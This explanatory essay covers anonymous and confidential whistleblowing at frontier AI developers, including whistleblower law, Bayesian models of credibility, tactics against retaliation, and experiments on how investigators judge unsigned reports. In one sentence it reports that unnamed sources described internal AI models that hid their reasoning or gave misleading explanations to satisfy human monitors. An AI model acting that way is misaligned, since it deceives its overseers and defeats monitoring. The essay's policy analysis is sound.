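# Anonymous whistleblowing about AI developers: who is believed and who is protected

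## Anonymous, confidential and named reports

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. Named whistleblowers sign what they write, confidential ones give their name only to a recipient who promises to keep it secret, and anonymous ones give it to nobody. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently spoken both with and without their names. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and criticised the industry's safety culture in a signed essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In November *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a warning about unreleased models.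 Mills's article does not name the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Anyone can look up what Robinson did at OpenAI and ask whether he has a grudge. Mills's sources are harder to punish, but readers cannot check them in the same way. Whether people will believe such a report is a separate question from whether the person who made it will be safe.

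### Twelve testers and a skipped test

In a hypothetical case, an AI company's safety policy requires it to test before every release whether the new model can help carry out cyberattacks. A team of twelve runs these tests. When one release is running late, a manager cancels the test and the company ships the model without it. One of the team members finds out.

A whistleblower can make a named report, such as a signed post. She can report confidentially by giving her name to a regulator and asking it to keep the name secret. She can also report anonymously, by using the company's hotline without giving her name or by putting an unsigned post online.

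| Route | Who knows her name | Who can ask her questions | Who can check that she is an insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed post | Everyone | Anyone | Anyone, by looking up her job |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The regulator's case staff | The regulator | The regulator |
| Unsigned hotline report | Nobody | Hotline staff, if the hotline has a reply mailbox | Nobody, unless she offers proof |
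| Unsigned post online | Nobody | Anyone, if she keeps the account and chooses to answer | Nobody, unless she offers proof |

The signed post is the easiest to act on. Some of the practice guides that Transparency International's *Confidentiality* draws on treat open reporting as the ideal, because the organisation can understand and address the concern quickly. The drawback is that her manager also reads the post and learns that she wrote it.

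The regulator's promise of secrecy has limits. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), its general law on whistleblowers, bars case staff from passing on the reporter's name, or anything from which others could deduce it, without her consent. But it allows disclosure where an investigation or court case requires it, for instance so that the accused can mount a defence. Recipients also sometimes reveal who confided in them. U4's *Overview of whistleblowing software*, a guide for anti-corruption agencies, gives the example of Adrian Lamo, who disclosed Chelsea Manning's identity to the US authorities.

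Many web platforms let investigators stay in contact with an anonymous reporter. As U4 describes it, the reporter receives a case number and a password, which she can use to log back in and answer the investigator's questions, while the software collects nothing that identifies her. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* warns that a recipient usually cannot reach an anonymous reporter afterwards, which is true of a letter or a single phone call. California now requires large frontier developers to run an internal process that accepts anonymous reports and gives the reporter monthly updates, according to the statute text at FindLaw.

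The hotline staff still don't know whether they are dealing with one of the twelve, but they may not need to, because the company can check its own test logs to see whether the test took place. Someone who reads the unsigned post online doesn't have those logs, so whether they should believe it depends almost entirely on who wrote it, and a tester, a stranger with a grudge or a rival's employee could have written the same words.

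A whistleblower's legal protection also depends on whom she tells. California's AI whistleblower statute, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects disclosures to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over her or over the problem. It does not list public posts, whether signed or anonymous.

### Hiding a name and hiding an attribute

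In a named report, the reporter speaks openly under her own name. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name but must keep it from others; Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* adds the usual condition that the recipient may reveal it only with the reporter's consent. In an anonymous report, the recipient does not know who the reporter is. A disclosure with two audiences can be of two kinds at once. For example, when a source meets a journalist in person and the journalist withholds her name, the report is confidential to the journalist and anonymous to readers. A hotline that advertises anonymity but asks for a company login offers only confidentiality.

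Authentication is proof that a reporter has some relevant attribute, such as employment at the company, whether or not it also reveals her name. Our tester wants to hide which of the twelve she is, but not that she is one of them, because that is what makes her worth listening to. The unsigned post hides both facts, the signed post reveals both to everybody, and the confidential report reveals both to the regulator. Ideally, she would like to prove to everybody that she is one of the twelve without telling anybody her name.

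Some existing arrangements offer a partial solution. Where the law requires reporters to identify themselves, U4 recommends that one body record the reporter's identity and another investigate the complaint under a dummy identity. In principle, the first body could confirm to the second that the reporter works on the testing team.

Even when authentication works perfectly, though, the attribute it confirms can help the employer identify the reporter. Thousands of people might fit the description "an employee of this company". "A member of the testing team" is far more persuasive in a report about skipped tests, but it might fit only twelve. If the employer has no other clue, its chance of guessing correctly rises from less than one in a thousand to one in twelve. The attributes that most increase a reporter's source credibility (how expert and trustworthy an audience considers her) tend to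 be the ones that few people share.

A reporter risks retaliation, which is harm done to her for reporting. The European Union counts threats and attempts as well as completed acts, and its examples include dismissal, demotion, bad references, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of its cases, a range because the public record has gaps. Dismissal from an AI company can be unusually expensive for the employee. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissed employees could lose lucrative future payouts.

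Anonymity usually makes a reporter safer but less likely to be believed, and it can also weaken her legal protection. Suppose the company correctly guesses that the tester made the report and fires her. Under the European Union directive, an anonymous reporter who is later identified still qualifies for protection, and a court must presume that the firing was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. But she first has to establish that she made the report. Transparency International notes that some organisations warn anonymous reporters that there may be no document linking them to the disclosure. A case number from the hotline would presumably help her establish that link, but a post from an account she has since deleted would not.

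### Why AI developers are a hard case

Everything so far would apply, with small changes, to a hospital or a bank. Several things make AI developers harder.

Only a handful of people at an AI developer may know a given fact, so the content of a report can reveal who sent it, however secure the channel is. If the tester writes only that the company skipped a safety test, suspicion falls on the twelve and on whichever managers knew. If she quotes the message that cancelled the test, it falls on the four people who received that message. She can protect herself by being vague, but Transparency International says organisations commonly urge anonymous reporters to include as much detail as possible, because a vague report is hard to investigate. The median organisation in the sample that Beri and Baker compiled had roughly 38,000 employees, but even at a company that size, she would be one of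 only four suspects if she quoted the message.

A second difficulty is that the conduct may be dangerous and still lawful. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, give an example close to the tester's case, in which a company releases a model without following its safety policy but may break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a worse case. A company's internal evaluation shows that a new model can plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal. The staff who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had already objected to protections that cover only illegal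 acts.

California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a developer that fails to comply with the Act now violates state law, so an employee who reports the failure is protected. The Act also protects reports of danger from a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The cyberattacks that Bullock and Arnold imagine cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the financial threshold, but they also cripple critical infrastructure and might qualify through injuries. Whether the Act would protect a report of the skipped test would depend on what it obliged the company to do and on how much harm the untested capability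 could cause.

Reports of dangerous but lawful conduct are also harder to verify. An investigator can check a suspected false invoice against a rule, but assessing a claim that "this model was not safe to release" requires a technical judgement on which experts may disagree, and the investigator may have no authority to demand the evidence.

If the tester's model has been released, outsiders can run their own experiments to find out whether it helps with cyberattacks, though not whether the company checked. If it hasn't been released, they can't find out either of these things. Bullock and Arnold argue that the people who built a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks, and according to Transformer, potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before release. Trade secrecy keeps other potential witnesses out, and Katyal's *Private Accountability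 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats whistleblower protection as one of the few counterweights to it. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped that requirement before the bill passed, and the state receives confidential summaries instead.

In the Axios story, for example, sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI responded by pointing to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In these replies, neither company confirmed or denied the particular test results, and readers cannot check them independently.

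Readers who cannot check a claim have to judge the person making it, and competition between AI companies makes that person's motives harder to judge. A handful of companies compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so a scandal at one benefits the others. IBTimes UK mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their public offering price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day the Axios story appeared. The timing doesn't establish that the story moved the price, but it is a understandable reason to ask who profits. A named critic can disclose her shareholdings and her next job, while readers would have no way to verify the same disclosures from an anonymous critic. Even named critics have their motives questioned. Transformer observes that tech companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee.

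Developers have a legitimate reason to look for leaks. Bullock and Arnold, who favour protection, concede that too broad a law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors. But a search that finds an employee selling trade secrets will also find a tester who blew the whistle.

### Kinds of evidence and their weak points

Research on these problems uses several methods, which tend to go wrong in different ways. Mathematical models start from assumptions about what reporters, employers and investigators want and know, and use them to work out how each would behave. These models are good at revealing effects that nobody had thought of, but their conclusions depend on the assumptions. Experiments can present the same accusation to randomly chosen groups with or without the accuser's name, so any difference in belief must come from the name or from chance. However, participants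 usually judge an invented case and have little to lose by getting it wrong.

Records from hotlines and regulators cover large numbers of real reports. A common measure is the substantiation rate, the share of closed reports in which an investigation confirmed at least part of the allegation. But reporters choose whether to sign. If people sign when they complain about a colleague's expenses and stay anonymous when they accuse the chief executive, a gap in substantiation rates between named and anonymous reports may reflect the subject of the reports rather than the missing name. The records also leave out whatever nobody reported, which may be a lot. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

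Technical analysis can establish that a system hides a name from a specified attacker, but it doesn't cover risks outside that specification. U4 notes that police caught John McAfee after journalists published a photograph with his GPS coordinates in its metadata. Encryption also wouldn't protect a tester who quotes a message that only she received.

Case reports show the whole course of an affair, including motives and consequences that databases don't record, but they are prone to selection bias. Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so their sample consists of famous people whose reports had some success. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute to the sampling, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous make poorer news stories.

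Finally, laws and company policies are easy to read and show what a whistleblower is formally entitled to, but they are poor evidence of what happens when she tries to use those rights. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer found that it offered few specific guarantees and that its reporting channels ran through the legal team, which would have to defend the company against the report.

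## Models of when an unsigned accusation should be believed

Someone who reads the tester's unsigned post has to decide how far to change their mind. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that depends on how much more likely such a post is if the company skipped the test than if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the company skipped the test, and that an insider would report a skipped test with probability 0.30 if it did and 0.03 if it didn't. An insider might make a false report because she misunderstood something or wants to hurt her manager.

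Of 1,000 companies like this one, 200 skip the test, and 60 of those produce a report. The other 800 run the test, and 24 of them produce a report anyway. Since 60 of the 84 reports are true, one report should raise the reader's belief that the company skipped the test from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent. From that starting point, the increase depends only on the ratio between the two reporting rates, 30 per cent and 3 per cent, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio (here, ten to one). If insiders were half as willing to speak in both situations, there would be fewer reports, but each would deserve the same belief. Silence is weak evidence of innocence, because belief falls only from 20 per cent to about 15 if nobody reports.

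### Adding a rival

Suppose a rival company posts the same charge with probability 0.10, whether or not it is true, and readers can't tell its post from an insider's. At least one post appears with probability 0.37 if the company skipped the test (1 − 0.70 × 0.90) and 0.127 if it didn't (1 − 0.97 × 0.90). The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2.9, and a reader who sees a post should be only about 42 per cent confident that the company skipped the test.

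When rivals can pose as insiders, retaliation also makes posts less credible. If fear of retaliation halves both of the insider's posting rates while the rival posts as often as before, belief after a post falls further, to about 34 per cent, because a larger share of posts come from the rival.

Cryptographic methods can prove that the writer is an employee without revealing a name. This rules out the rival and restores confidence in the accusation to 71 per cent, but the writer could still be an employee with a grudge. If insiders made false reports with probability 0.10 instead of 0.03, an authenticated report would justify only 43 per cent confidence, about the same as an unauthenticated post that the rival might have written.

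A second authenticated report, if it is independent of the first, multiplies the odds by ten again and raises belief to about 96 per cent. A copy of the first report adds nothing, because it would appear whenever the first one did, whether the charge was true or false. The 96 per cent figure assumes independence, which is doubtful in a team of twelve who work together every day. Two testers who both heard about the cancelled test from the same colleague count as one source. An investigator would learn more by asking each of them how she knows than by collecting a third report.

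### Threats, and how garbling weakens them

The insider's 0.30 depends on what she expects to happen afterwards, which the person she accuses can influence. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a game between three parties. An agent may misbehave, a monitor sees whether he does and can send a message that nobody can verify, and a principal decides whether to intervene. In the tester's case, these would be the manager, the tester and a regulator. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate against the tester if the regulator intervenes.

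Suppose the regulator investigates the manager whenever the tester accuses him and never otherwise. The manager can then work out whether she accused him without seeing her message, because an investigator arrives only if she did. He can threaten to punish her if an investigator arrives, so she will face punishment if she speaks and not if she stays silent. If the threat silences her, no investigator comes and he never has to carry it out.

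The remedy is garbling, which means altering some answers or actions at random at a known rate, so that none of them proves what a particular person said. Suppose the regulator always investigates when the tester accuses the manager, and also investigates one time in five when she doesn't. If the manager punishes her after every investigation, a punishment that does her 10 units of harm now does 2 units on average even when she stays silent, so speaking adds only 8. To deter her as much as before, he has to threaten 12.5 units. He also has to punish a silent tester one time in five, which hurts him too if she is hard to replace. And he learns less from each investigation. If he put the chance of an accusation at 30 per cent beforehand, an investigation now raises it to 68 per cent, whereas without garbling it would have made him certain.

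The drawback is that the regulator sometimes investigates managers whom nobody has accused. It must also avoid looking more eager when it has a real tip.

The result depends on the manager learning about the report only through the intervention. This assumption can easily fail in a small AI team. If the investigator asks for the message that cancelled the test, the manager can infer that one of its four recipients talked, even if the regulator has carried out many random investigations elsewhere. The regulator would do better to demand the complete test logs after a random share of releases and make the same demand after a tip. Even then, a developer that releases only a few major models a year gives the regulator few occasions for random checks. A manager who doesn't mind losing staff could also punish the whole team.

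### Recovering the true number from garbled answers

An investigator can garble answers as well as investigations, a method that researchers have since tested in the field. Suppose the investigator asks every employee whether a manager has cancelled a required safety test. Software records every "yes" as "yes", but it also records 20 per cent of the "no" answers as "yes". If *t* is the share of employees who really answered "yes", then

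recorded share = *t* + 0.20 × (1 − *t*)

and therefore

*t* = (recorded share − 0.20) / 0.80.

If the software records 36 per cent "yes", the true share is 0.16 / 0.80, or 20 per cent. The investigator gets a good estimate for the whole group without knowing who accused anyone. Of the 36 recorded accusations per 100 employees, 20 are real and 16 come from the software, so if "yes" appears beside the tester's name, there is a 56 per cent chance that she gave that answer.

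This protects her only if her manager hesitates to punish people on a 56 per cent suspicion. The formula also recovers what people answered, which may differ from what happened. If some employees accuse the manager out of spite, the 20 per cent includes their answers.

The method needs a large group. Among 1,000 employees, the random flips mostly cancel out, and the estimate will usually be within a couple of percentage points of the true share. The method is nearly useless with twelve testers. If the software records four "yes" answers out of twelve, the formula gives a true share of 17 per cent, or two accusers. But if nobody had accused anyone, the software would record four or more "yes" answers about 21 per cent of the time. A lower garbling rate would make the estimate more accurate, but it would also expose the testers more.

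### Accusers who wait for each other

Potential accusers often look at whether anyone else has spoken before they decide. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) models this for sexual misconduct, where hard evidence is often missing. A guilty person may harm one victim in each of two periods. An innocent person may instead meet people with a grudge, whom Lee and Suen call potential libellers. They deliberately give victims and libellers the same incentives. Each gains the same amount if the authorities arrest the accused, and each bears a personal burden for reporting, which varies from person to person. In the main version of the model, the authorities act only after two accusations.

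A potential accuser has a reason to wait. If nobody else comes forward, she avoids the burden of a useless report, and if somebody does, she can join in. But she also has a reason to go first, because a public accusation will prompt anyone else who has been waiting to come forward. Lee and Suen assume that a true victim thinks a second accuser is more likely to exist than a libeller does, because offenders tend to reoffend. Victims therefore gain more from going first and do it more often. This makes a prompt accusation more credible than it would be if everyone reported automatically. An accusation made long after the event, once another accuser has spoken, is less credible than a prompt one.

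In Lee and Suen's numerical example, a victim thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that another victim exists, and a libeller thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that another libeller exists. They calculate that 41 per cent of victims and 17 per cent of libellers accuse immediately. The figure for victims seems to be a small error, since solving their equation with these numbers gives 45 per cent. The correction changes the likelihood ratios slightly but not their order. The last column below applies the corrected ratios to a reader whose prior is 20 per cent.

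| What the authorities receive | Likelihood ratio in Lee and Suen | Corrected ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt accusation | 1.88 | 2.05 | 34% |
| A prompt accusation, then a delayed one | 5.14 | 5.23 | 57% |
| Two prompt accusations | 7.24 | 7.89 | 66% |
| Two accusations, if everyone always accused at once | 3 | 3 | 43% |

The bottom row also describes what happens under escrow, where a third party stores an accusation and releases it only when a second one matches it. By 2017, eight American universities had adopted one such system, Callisto. Accusers lose almost nothing by storing an accusation, so in the model victims and libellers all do so immediately and their behaviour no longer differs. If a university requires a likelihood ratio of 4 before it acts, two ordinary accusations would be enough but two from Callisto wouldn't, so victims would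 have no reason to use the system. Lee told the American Economic Association that sealing an allegation eliminates the encouragement effect.

Lee and Suen point out that journalists sometimes act as an escrow too, holding a story until they have several accusers. Mills's Axios article, with more than two dozen sources, may have worked partly this way. Readers can't tell how many of those sources spoke before knowing that others had.

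If the authorities act on a single accusation, nobody needs to go first to encourage others, and the only remaining strategic temptation is to leave the burden of accusing to someone else. That temptation is strongest for people who expect there to be other accusers, and they are mostly honest. In this version of the model, libellers therefore accuse sooner than victims, so the authorities should act on a single accusation only if their standard of proof is very low. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous release because of one tip would face this difficulty, but could reduce it by checking the tip first.

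Lee and Suen's main assumption, that honest accusers are more likely than liars to expect others to come forward, fits a small AI team well. A tester who saw the cancelled test knows that several colleagues probably saw it too, while someone who invented the story knows that they didn't. But the tester's accusation can encourage those colleagues to come forward only if they can see that she has made it, and they can't see a report to a hotline or regulator.

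An unsigned public post is visible, but it weakens another part of the argument, that incentives are equal. A rival gains from the publicity even if no authority acts, and Lee and Suen find that such private gains make accusations less credible. They also find that accusations are more credible when liars risk exposure and punishment, and this risk is lower for a writer nobody can identify.

Lee and Suen are suspicious of late accusations, but they note that retaliation may harm an accuser much less once she has left the firm. A tester who waits until she has resigned may therefore be protecting herself, and investigators can infer little about her honesty from the delay unless they know what she would have risked by speaking earlier.

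### When several accusations prove less than they seem to

Several individually weak accusations can look conclusive together. Suppose a judge requires a 90 per cent probability of guilt to convict, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a defendant committed each of two independent offences. He has to acquit on both charges, although the chance that the defendant committed at least one is 96 per cent. Some legal scholars have proposed convicting on that combined probability. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows that this can backfire once offenders and witnesses know the rule.

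In one model, a manager has two opportunities to break the rules, and a different employee watches each one. An employee who accuses him risks retaliation, especially if he is acquitted. She may also have a private reason for wanting him convicted or cleared. When the punishment is very large compared with what the manager gains from an offence, a judge who uses the combined probability convicts only if both employees accuse him.

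The manager responds by never committing more than one offence. An employee who sees an offence can therefore infer that the other employee saw nothing and probably won't support her, so she becomes more reluctant to speak. An employee who saw nothing but dislikes the manager infers that the other employee may well have seen something, and becomes more willing to accuse him. True accusations become rarer relative to false ones, so the judge learns less from an accusation and the manager has less to fear from breaking the rules.

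With more than two witnesses, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse the manager. As more witnesses are added, each becomes more likely to accuse him, but the judge learns less from all their reports together.

Pei and Strulovici find two solutions. The judge can decide each charge separately, so that one employee's credibility no longer depends on the other's. Or lawmakers can reduce the punishment, so that one accusation is sometimes enough to convict. An employee who sees one offence then has reason to think that her colleague has seen another, and true accusations become more common. Fewer managers offend, but those who do may commit several offences.

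In their 2021 revision, Pei and Strulovici work out when to require both accusers and when to let each accusation add equally to the chance of conviction. The better rule depends on how often witnesses want to convict an innocent person and on how many wrongful convictions the rule's designer will accept. Pei and Strulovici summarise witnesses' honesty in an index that rises as motives for false accusation become rarer. Suppose the index is 4. If the designer accepts that 10 per cent of convicted managers are innocent of both offences, requiring both accusers is better by their formula, and the manager commits about 0.9 offences on average. If the designer accepts a third, counting the accusations separately is better, and the average is about 0.48, compared with 0.67 if both accusers were required. Both calculations assume that the gain from an offence is tiny compared with the punishment.

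Neither of the main conditions clearly holds at an AI developer. A fine could easily be small next to the revenue from an early release. The twelve testers all had a chance to see the same cancelled test, so if one saw it, the others are more likely to have seen it too. The model fits better if a manager skips a cyberattack test in one team and a bioweapons test in another, and the teams don't talk to each other.

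Lee and Suen say this is why they disagree with an earlier version of Pei and Strulovici's model. In Lee and Suen's model, an honest accuser expects more fellow accusers than a liar does, while in Pei and Strulovici's she expects fewer. An investigator with two anonymous reports from an AI company should therefore find out whether they describe the same event. If they do, the main worry is that one reporter copied the other. If they describe separate events, the investigator should judge each on its own evidence before combining them.

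### Why the reporter's motive changes the best policy

A regulator's response to reports also affects who sends them. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) model employees' behaviour under competing psychological theories of why people blow the whistle, then ask how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how severely it should punish the wrongdoing it finds. The best policy depends on which theory is right, but in general it involves neither the maximum penalty nor routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs nothing. Arce, in *Corporate Virtue*, models behaviour that evolves over time and also finds that the extent of violations and the proportionality of punishment depend partly on the whistleblower's motivation.

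A tougher policy can make complaints less credible, which is one reason a regulator might ignore complaints it could investigate for free. Suppose the government doubles the fine for skipping a safety test. An employee who wants revenge now has more reason to report, whether or not the charge is true. An employee who likes the company and only wants it to run the test may keep quiet for fear of ruining it. If the probability of a false report rises from 0.03 to 0.06 and the probability of a true one falls from 0.30 to 0.20, an authenticated report raises the regulator's belief in the charge from 20 per cent to only 45 per cent, compared with 71 per cent before the fine doubled. If most employees reported out of conscience whatever the penalty, the higher fine would reduce the credibility of reports much less.

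Beri and Baker cite Heyes and Kapur's result as a reason to study what motivates whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent of the people in their 30 cases seem to have had a moral motive, and money played a part in 27 per cent, although rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker tried to correct for flattering self-descriptions by comparing several accounts of each case. An investigator still can't use their sample of well-known cases to tell whether the false-report rate at an AI company is closer to 0.03 or to 0.10, because such samples rarely include people whose accusations collapsed.

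People with the same job title on a small AI team may also have different motives. A tester who owns shares in her employer has a reason not to invent an accusation, because she loses money if it lowers their value. A tester who has already accepted a job at a competitor may gain from the same accusation, and proof of employment would not distinguish her from the first tester.

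## Experiments on how investigators and readers judge unsigned reports

In theory, an unsigned accusation deserves less belief if a rival could have written it. Experiments can show whether people discount it, and by how much. Most of the professionals in these experiments have been auditors, accountants and company directors judging allegations of accounting fraud. The experiment on directors is the most dramatic, but it is unreliable.

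### A retracted experiment on company directors

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires every listed company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts, to provide a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) reports an experiment on 83 experienced committee members. Each read an allegation that executives had falsified the company's financial reports. The allegation came through an anonymous or a non-anonymous channel, and posed a high or a low threat to the reputation of the director who would have to investigate it. The directors then judged its credibility and decided how much to spend on an investigation.

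According to the paper, anonymous reports received lower credibility ratings and less money, as did reports that threatened the director. In a University of New Hampshire press release about the study, *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds*, Rose said committee members often chose not to investigate an anonymous allegation even when it was very serious. He thought anonymity gave directors "a way to rationalize decisions to ignore allegations" and called for an independent third party to assess the allegations instead.

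The journal retracted the paper in 2015. Hunton had generated the data, and his former employer, Bentley University, had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his coauthors' knowledge. According to the retraction notice, *Retraction* (Hunton and Rose, 2015), he supplied nothing to support the data when asked, so nobody can confirm that they are valid. Retraction Watch reported in *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) that Rose himself had requested the retraction within a day or two of receiving Bentley's report.

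Nobody has shown that Hunton invented the data in this paper, and its conclusion may still be right. But the paper is not evidence for that conclusion, and its effect sizes can't be used to predict how directors behave.

### Discounting or making excuses

Rose's explanation is still worth testing, because a director might distrust an anonymous report for two different reasons. One is that the report really is weaker evidence. Young (2015), in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*, recounts a long-standing argument by the whistleblowing researchers Near and Miceli that an investigator can't assess the status, integrity or motives of someone unknown. The other is that a director who would be embarrassed by a scandal would rather not find one, and can use the missing name as an excuse to discount the report.

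An experiment can test whether a director is discounting weak evidence or looking for an excuse by varying both whether a report is signed and whether it threatens him. Suppose a name adds 6 points to a report's credibility when the director has nothing to lose. If he is only discounting weak evidence, a name should also add about 6 points when the report threatens him. If he is looking for an excuse, it should add more, perhaps 20, because he can no longer object that the report is anonymous. Showing only that directors doubt threatening reports would suggest self-interest, but not that anonymity helps them act on it.

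Even a general effect of threat need not be a sign of bias. In Guthrie's (2008) *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, the threatening allegation was that wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls (its checks against error and fraud), and the milder one was that they had got around the controls. An auditor who has already examined those controls and found them sound has an honest reason to doubt the threatening version.

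### Chief audit executives

Guthrie tested 47 chief audit executives, who head their companies' internal audit departments, and 47 deputies. They averaged 13 years in internal audit. They were suitable participants because a survey Guthrie cites found that chief audit executives were responsible for following up anonymous allegations at 71 per cent of the companies sampled. She adapted her case from an earlier version of Hunton and Rose's study but collected new responses.

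The executives found anonymous reports less credible than non-anonymous ones, but they didn't allocate significantly less money to investigating them. Their comments suggest that they deliberately put their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012) reports the same credibility gap among 79 chief audit executives and deputies. The article seems to draw on the same experiment, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

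The thesis and the article differ on the effect of threat. In both, participants rated allegations of exploited weaknesses as less credible. The thesis found no significant difference in the money allocated, while the article found that these allegations received more. If the article is right, that counts against the idea that auditors were making excuses, because someone who wants to bury an allegation wouldn't give it a larger budget. But the result changed with the sample, so it is a weak basis for any conclusion.

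A more basic problem is that participants who read the supposedly threatening version didn't report feeling significantly more threatened than the others, although they did feel more responsible for the wrongdoing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people behave under threat.

Guthrie contrasted her diligent auditors with the reluctant directors in Hunton and Rose's study, but that study's data were retracted, so the contrast is not evidence of how directors would respond. Directors' responses matter in practice because directors make up the audit committee, and several of Guthrie's participants said they would get as much money as they needed from it.

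Investigators can rationally doubt a report and still pay for a full investigation. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and catching a real fraud early saves the company $1 million. The investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 5 per cent, so an investigator who is 71 per cent confident in a signed report and 42 per cent confident in an unsigned one should investigate both. She should also spend about the same on each, because the cost depends on how many records she must examine. Anonymity would change her decision only if the allegation were so minor or vague that it would barely be worth pursuing even if signed.

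### When the investigator can ask questions

Many hotlines let an anonymous reporter log back in and answer questions. Young tested how this affects a reporter's credibility, using 301 compliance and accounting professionals recruited through their professional associations. Each played an outside consultant to a fictional maker of coated glass. In the scenario, an employee reports that the chief executive wants to backdate invoices and shipping documents to move about $2 million of revenue into the previous year, which would reduce that year's reported loss by about $1 million.

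Participants read a transcript of messages between an employee and an investigator. In half the groups the employee was a named accountant, Bob Jenkins, and in the other half he was anonymous. In the longer exchanges the investigator promises to keep Jenkins's identity confidential, so his report is confidential rather than fully open. Young also varied how much the employee disclosed and whether he replied to the investigator's request for more information. Participants rated credibility from 0 to 100.

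| What the employee sent | Anonymous | Named | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the facts at once | 72.7 | 78.3 | 5.6 |
| All the facts at once, then a reply that added nothing | 78.5 | 77.5 | −1.0 |
| Half the facts, then the rest when asked | 73.8 | 81.0 | 7.2 |
| Half the facts, then a reply that added nothing | 71.9 | 76.9 | 5.0 |
| Half the facts, then silence | 64.7 | 80.5 | 15.8 |

Across all five versions, the anonymous employee averaged 72.3 and the named one 78.8, a modest gap of 6.5 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Young's thesis describes the anonymous ratings as over 32 percentage points lower, but that figure is the sum of the five gaps.

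Ignoring the investigator's question lowered only the anonymous employee's credibility. When he gave half the facts and then didn't answer, his credibility was 16 points below that of a named employee, Jenkins, who did the same. It rose by 9 points if he supplied the rest, and by 7 if he replied only that he had told all he was willing to tell. Participants may have taken Jenkins's silence for fear and the anonymous employee's for a sign of a hoax. Each group had only about 30 members, so differences of a few points between rows could easily be due to chance.

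Young concludes that a two-way channel can make anonymous reporters as credible as named ones. His main test compared anonymous employees who supplied the missing facts on request with named employees who sent a single message. The anonymous employees scored 5.6 points lower, but he treated the two groups as equal because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). That result doesn't show that they are equal, because by the usual 95 per cent standard his data are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage for the anonymous employees to a deficit of almost 13 points.

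The published version, *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020), follows the same reasoning. It reports a credibility gap for one-way reports but no statistically significant gap for two-way ones. Yet in the thesis data, the gap was no smaller when the employee supplied the facts over several messages than when he sent them all at once. Dialogue seems useful for reducing the suspicion that silence creates about an incomplete report, but it does not seem to close the gap. Bradley University's Center for Cybersecurity and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supported the published study.

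These results suggest that the tester who knows about the skipped cyberattack test should put everything she safely can in her first message and then keep checking the mailbox. If investigators ask for something that would identify her, it is probably better to write back and refuse than to stop replying.

### Why the budgets came out equal

Participants also decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on investigating. On average, they allocated about $60,400 to the anonymous reports and $60,900 to the named ones. Even allowing for chance, these results are hard to reconcile with an average gap of more than about $7,000 in either direction.

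Young offers two explanations. Every participant considered the same serious allegation, which may have seemed worth the same investigation whoever made it. Alternatively, participants may have been less inclined to spend money on an anonymous report but also expected it to be harder to investigate, and the two effects cancelled out. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because Young didn't vary the seriousness of the allegation or ask participants what the money was for.

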